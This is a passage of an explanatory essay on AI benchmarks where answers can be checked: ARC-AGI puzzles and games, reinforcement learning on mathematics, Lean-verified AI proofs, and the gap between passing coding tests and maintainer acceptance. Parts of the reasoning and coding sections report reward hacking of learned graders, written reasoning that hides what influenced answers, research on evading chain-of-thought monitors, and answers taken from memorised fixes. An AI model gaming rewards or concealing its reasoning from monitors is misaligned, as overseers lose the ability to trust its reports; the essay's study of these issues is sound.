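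A puzzle might have two worked examples. In the first, the input has a red shape of three cells, a blue one of five and a green one of nine, and only the green shape remains in the output. In the second, a yellow shape of eight cells remains and a green one of four disappears. Most people would conclude that the rule is to keep the largest shape, which Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists among typical rules. But both examples also fit the rule "keep every shape with more than seven cells". If a new input has shapes of ten and twelve cells, the first rule keeps only the larger shape and the second keeps both. Logic alone doesn't settle which rule is right, so the solver has to share the designer's sense of which is the natural one.

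The puzzles rely only on what their designers call core knowledge, meaning elementary ideas that need no schooling, and are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Some puzzles in the original set could be solved by brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of possible rules until one fits. The second version was designed to prevent this, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains. Each task in it had been solved by at least two people without special training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests.

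In May 2025, the best AI system scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 95.0% by September 2026, and its successor GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. Claims made in 2025 that language models couldn't solve these puzzles were therefore soon out of date.

It's less clear what a high score requires. Cognizant, a technology company, trained a model with only 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on ARC puzzles. The largest language models have many thousands of times as many. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A specialised system can therefore do well on the older puzzles without broad knowledge.

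### Games that withhold the goal

The solver of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at least knows that the task is to produce a grid. But ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video-game worlds without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

In one game, the screen shows a container and a small picture in the top left corner. One control rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the goal is to reproduce the picture by rotating the container to the right position before pouring the paint. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed at this in spring 2026. The model had identified the rotation control by its fourth action and the paint control by its sixth, but it never combined them to match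 the picture. In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the screen for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory.

The scoring rewards efficient exploration. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula used at launch. For each level, the number of actions a human player needed was divided by the number the system needed, and the result was squared. The human player was the second-best of ten first-time players, and beating that player did not raise the score further. If the human needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scored 1%. People could solve every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

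Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the March release, 0.37%. The April revision of ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores rose sharply from July onward.

| Model | Month (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
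| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models are second-hand. They come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site about results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

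Finding a goal by acting seems to be a separate ability from inferring a rule from examples. In November, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar gap, but factors outside the model partly explain it.

### Why one model has two scores

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness. The model generates private reasoning before each action, and the harness discarded that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

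OpenAI changed two settings so that the system kept its reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long record and continues from the summary instead of dropping parts of it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers a harness unfair if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, provided testers report them along with the cost. An earlier test shows why he objects to specialised harnesses. With a harness that people had written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

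ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

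That objection is right about comparisons between models. But the adapter score still seems the better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and human players also remember their thoughts from a minute ago. The standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

The 37-point difference between the two harnesses means that anyone deciding how much to leave to such a system needs to test the model together with the software they will actually use. The higher-scoring arrangement is also harder to inspect, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, whereas anyone running the standard harness can read the notes.

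### Unstated rules in small worlds

With the adapter, Astra at its maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and before the launch it had wrongly expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Astra's notes suggest how it succeeded. It recorded each game's objects and controls in its own compact code, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it write and run programs, it built simulators and planners for individual games and checked their predictions against what happened on screen. In effect, it built itself the sort of rules and simulator that DeepMind's programmers had given AlphaGo Zero.

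This is good evidence that models can now infer unstated rules and goals in at least some settings, but weaker evidence that they can do so in any setting. Developers knew the format from March onwards, and because a program can score every game, they could train models on similar games, as they do with mathematics problems that have checkable answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they did this.

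One independent test suggests that practice on similar games accounts for part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move, which looks more like recognising a type of game than working out its rules. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. This is a single benchmark, and the comparison predates Astra, so it doesn't establish how the later models reached scores near 100%.

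ARC Prize notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the player sees it immediately. The game also shows which level the player is on, so a player who guesses the goal correctly soon gets confirmation. The goal is hidden from the player, but it is still defined in a program that can detect when the player has reached it.

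The evidence therefore best supports the conclusion that models have learned to infer unstated rules in small closed worlds with fast feedback. Less tidy tests, such as simulated businesses that run for months, could show whether this ability extends further. ARC Prize is also preparing a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027, which Faisal reports will require solvers to come up with new ideas.

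## Mathematics, where the answer can be checked

A program can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem, just as it can check the result of an ARC-AGI-3 game. If the answer is a number, the program can mark millions of attempts at almost no cost. Developers have used this automatic marking to build reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

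### From marking steps to marking answers

Earlier, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people grade about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. They trained a second model to predict these grades and used it to choose among 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The chosen attempt was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the second model was trained only on whether final answers were right.

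Step marks help because they show where a solution goes wrong. A mark on the final answer covers the whole solution, which may run to thousands of words. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) say in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this is why it is difficult to assign credit to individual steps. Step marks are expensive, though, and the people who give them have to be able to follow every step.

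In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was rewarded only for giving a correct final answer and following the required format. They avoided using a second model to grade responses because, in their experience, a model finds ways during long training to score well with such a grader without doing better work. They also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back.

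### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The training started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model that had learned from text but had no further instruction in how to reason. For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers. A program compared each with the known answer, or ran it against test cases if the question asked for code. Each answer then received a score relative to its group, called its advantage:

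A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where r is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose the group has eight answers, with each correct answer earning 1 and each wrong one earning 0. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

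| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training then makes every part of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep this stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

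If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing about the mathematics. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which programmers handle by adding a tiny constant). The reward for format can still differ between answers, but that only teaches layout. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups of 16, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

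Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common answer from several attempts. The first preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reported 71.0% for single attempts, and the 77.9% figure comes from the version Nature published in September 2025.

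As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it more often checked earlier steps and switched to another approach. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, but not examples written by people.

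That claim is fair for the reinforcement learning, but the base model had already learned from a vast amount of human-written text, including some worked mathematics. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit the base model with "substantial potential" that the training unlocks.

### A formal goal and an informal method

DeepSeek's researchers formalised only what counts as a right answer and left the model to work out how to reach one, much as DeepMind's programmers had done for Go. So the model's success on AIME is no evidence that anyone can now state how mathematicians think.

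R1-Zero's reasoning was often difficult to read and mixed English and Chinese within one answer. To build its public model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with thousands of examples in a more conversational style. An early version made this way scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought the final model to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues also added a reward for staying in one language and found that it slightly lowered performance.

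Skill at checkable problems carried over only partly to other work. One round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, only from 50.1 to 55.8. The large gains on general requests came later, from other kinds of data and from a learned model of what users prefer. DeepSeek used rewards from this preference model only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model being trained to exploit them. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people wherever a program can check the result, but say that tasks without such a check, such as writing, remain an open problem.

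### Whether the written steps show the real reasoning

A reasoning model's correct answer earns the same reward whether the written steps before it are sound, irrelevant or wrong. The reward therefore gives no reason to expect the steps to describe how the model reached its answer, even though they appear to.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The accounts that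 left out the hint were on average longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

The same researchers tested whether rewarding correct answers makes the steps more honest. It did at first, but honesty levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their steps mentioned it less than 2% of the time, so reading the steps would rarely have caught it.

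The result has a limit, because a model can use such a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the written steps are more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without them. In their tests, models struggled to hide such work from a monitor unless they received substantial help. A model probably needs the long calculation in an AIME solution to reach its answer. But the calculation may not show why the model chose that approach over another, and choosing an approach is the part of a mathematician's skill that is hardest to put into words.

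### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers also disagree about what the training adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the dozens or hundreds.

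For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Given 50 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but it can now solve only the first problem, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

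One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so random guessing would find it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right, and on this measure the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and when they read some of the solutions to hard problems themselves, they found valid reasoning in most of them. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, which is quicker than reading it but relies on the kind of unreliable marker that DeepSeek had avoided.

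Liu and colleagues at Nvidia objected that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025) they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tasks the range of problems it could solve still shrank.

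These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A group of answers with none correct gives no training signal, so training has to begin with problems the model sometimes solves. As it improves on those, it may begin to solve some harder problems, which then give a signal too. The evidence from Yue and colleagues is good for the models they tested but only weakly supports a general limit.

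The 2026 results on open problems make a general limit even less plausible. A model can't have learned the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, and no one would expect a base model to produce a long research proof in a few hundred attempts. But these results don't establish what reinforcement learning contributed, because the companies haven't published how they trained the models, and the systems had far more computing power and time than those in the earlier studies.

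### From numbers to proofs

Problems with numerical answers no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026 it declared the hardest level, Tier 4, saturated.

Most research in mathematics aims for a proof rather than a numerical answer. When its model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish that a proof is correct without expert review. Finding out whether a problem is still open also takes an expert. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports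 a correction from Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had missed.

Genuine results followed within months. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's later *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems.

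A computer can also check proofs if they are written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel's result can serve as a reward, just as checking a numerical answer can. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs in Lean, and with a companion program for geometry it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

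Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone entering it into Lean left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of a trivial statement.

### The 722 manuscripts

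On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they claim progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chat service.

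Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

About 42% of the main results did have one, according to the repository itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how often it succeeds.

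A Lean file attached to a paper is weaker evidence than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, warned on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on these files. The post counts about 38 results, out of the 290 that came with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted this passage, believed that the code for another of the papers had the same gap.

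People have been slow to check the results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. The release is therefore strong evidence that a model can produce many correct proofs of new results, but it is not yet strong evidence that most of the 722 are correct.

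### Matching the proof to the problem

For both of OpenAI's most prominent claims that autumn, it was unclear exactly what Lean had checked. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the code probably does prove the result, but by a different argument, which would mean that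 Lean never checked the proof in the paper.

The second claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as sound mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that the statement in about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calling the proof a "very important milestone".

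Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. The kernel can't resolve this, because both sides can accept that the code proves the stated theorem. They disagree about whether that theorem solves the problem, and judging that takes people who understand the physics and the purpose of the question.

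### A proof that nobody fully understands

The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function. Those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The volunteers made four checks:

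1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had examined it long before this proof existed.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, which guards against a mistake in any one of them.

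The last check mattered because Lean's developers had published an account of a flaw in its kernel only that August. The volunteers ran the check on a plain export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors or hidden assumptions.

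This task was specified about as completely as any has been. The statement was fixed in advance, a program could check any attempt, and a failed attempt harmed nobody. A model can work for days under those conditions without anyone approving its steps, because the result of the check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. Even so, Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics.

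Mathematicians also want to know *why* a theorem is true, which Lean cannot test. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proved none of them outright. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. Its president said the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

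The same gap appeared in the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A journal editor judges whether a submission is right, whether it is clear and whether its question was worth answering. A program can mark only correctness, and models have improved at that much faster than at writing papers that other mathematicians can use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would more likely do lasting damage than help.

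## Software that passes its tests but is not accepted

In software, as in mathematics, people in the field may not want work that a program has marked as correct. Researchers have measured this gap more closely in software. Software also suits machine learning better than any other practical field, because programmers already write automatic tests for their own use. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. For example, a test for a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Large projects have thousands of tests, and a developer can use the results as a reward when training a model, with little extra work.

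Models do especially well when the tests cover everything a program should do. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code and has to match its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. The researchers estimated that this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. However, the model may have seen the original code in training, and no model rebuilt the largest programs. Most software work also has no finished original to compare against, so the tests cover only part of what people want.

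### How SWE-bench Verified uses tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard measure of how well models program. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) that someone later resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its solution. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which guards against breaking something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

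In a real project, once a change passes its tests, it goes to a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the code.

### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept such changes. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 tasks, written by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

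METR didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from. It asked them to accept each change or request revisions, as they would in their own project, and to give a main reason for each rejection. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. In the main results, METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected.

Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers accept its work on 34%, the raw gap is 36 points. After the correction, the acceptance rate becomes 50% and the gap is 20 points. The test score stays at 70% because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

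The gap averaged 34.9 points across the five models before the correction and 24.2 after it. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on only 47 changes, so the true value could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, the study can't show whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

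Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a change:

- the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards
- the change broke other code
- the change didn't properly solve the problem

The last two are functional failures that the tests missed but better tests might have caught, so the gap isn't only a matter of taste. Claude Opus 4 was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality.

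METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

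### Correct work that fails the tests

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer could solve the problem without creating a function of that name, but the tests would then stop with an error.

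Other tests checked for work that the task description had not requested. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, was based on a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A model can pass such tests if it has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the exact parameter the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

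Scale Labs tried to avoid these faults in *SWE-Bench Pro* by having experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review still flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It explained that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, which people have often discussed at length, and were never meant to define every acceptable solution.

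These audits also bear on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had failed a valid change. But the faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so valid changes may have failed more often than METR's small check suggests. If they did, the true gap is somewhat smaller. METR avoided this problem in another comparison by counting only changes that passed the tests, and maintainers still accepted AI-written changes less often than human ones.

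Adding tests can catch more errors, but it can also reject correct work and still miss faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written changes that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Of these, 60 failed a stronger set of tests. Eight of those 60 turned out to be correct, and seven of the eight had failed because the stronger tests required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as a name or the wording of a message. Three of the 30 changes that passed both sets were wrong because they failed on an input that no test covered.

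### What maintainers know that tests leave out

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a change that works but isn't acceptable. Their company, Cognition, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an AI programmer called Devin. The task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream, where `LOG_WARNING` also writes.

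The user sees the same message either way. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. Tests don't catch the problem the maintainer objects to because they run on the code as it is now, before anyone has made such a change. A rule to "use `LOG_WARNING` for warnings" leaves out its purpose, much as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did.

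Maintainers also judge whether anyone needs the change. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that many submissions to the database project he helps maintain describe the code in detail but give little context about the problem it solves. Other judgements are harder to define. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at submissions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". That remark could reflect skill at spotting careless work or just prejudice, and the maintainer may not know which.

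People can write down much of the rest. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned maintainers' review comments into separate tests, for instance on compatibility, and found that many AI-written repairs passed the ordinary tests but failed these. For FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for 150 tasks and marked some of these criteria as "blockers", which a change must meet to be acceptable.

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
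|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests, if necessary after a language model has adapted them to the names used in the new code |
| The tests that come with the change are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code meets the project's build and style rules | Runs the project's own tools |
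| The code fits the project's design and is easy to read | A language model grades it against a written description |

This took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. Each author tried to get a good score with deliberately bad work, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly failed it. The result is good evidence that maintainers can state much of what they want from a particular change, but weaker evidence that they could state it in general, since the criterion about long warnings does not help with the next task. Somebody also had to think of that criterion, which is easier after seeing a model make the mistake.

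### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. FrontierCode is the nearest substitute, although its maintainers write criteria instead of reviewing each change. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version and 45.5% on a new set of larger tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The June and October figures aren't strictly comparable because of the revision. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a run now scores zero if the model looked up a solution online.

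A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all earns points according to how many other criteria it satisfies, so these scores aren't acceptance rates. They are still far below what similar models achieve when only tests count. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the software company Snowflake tried agents on 65 changes that its own engineers had made and accepted. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, passed the tests on 62 of them in at least one of three tries. Because the tasks differ, this comparison can't measure the gap between passing tests and being accepted, but it suggests that newer models haven't closed it.

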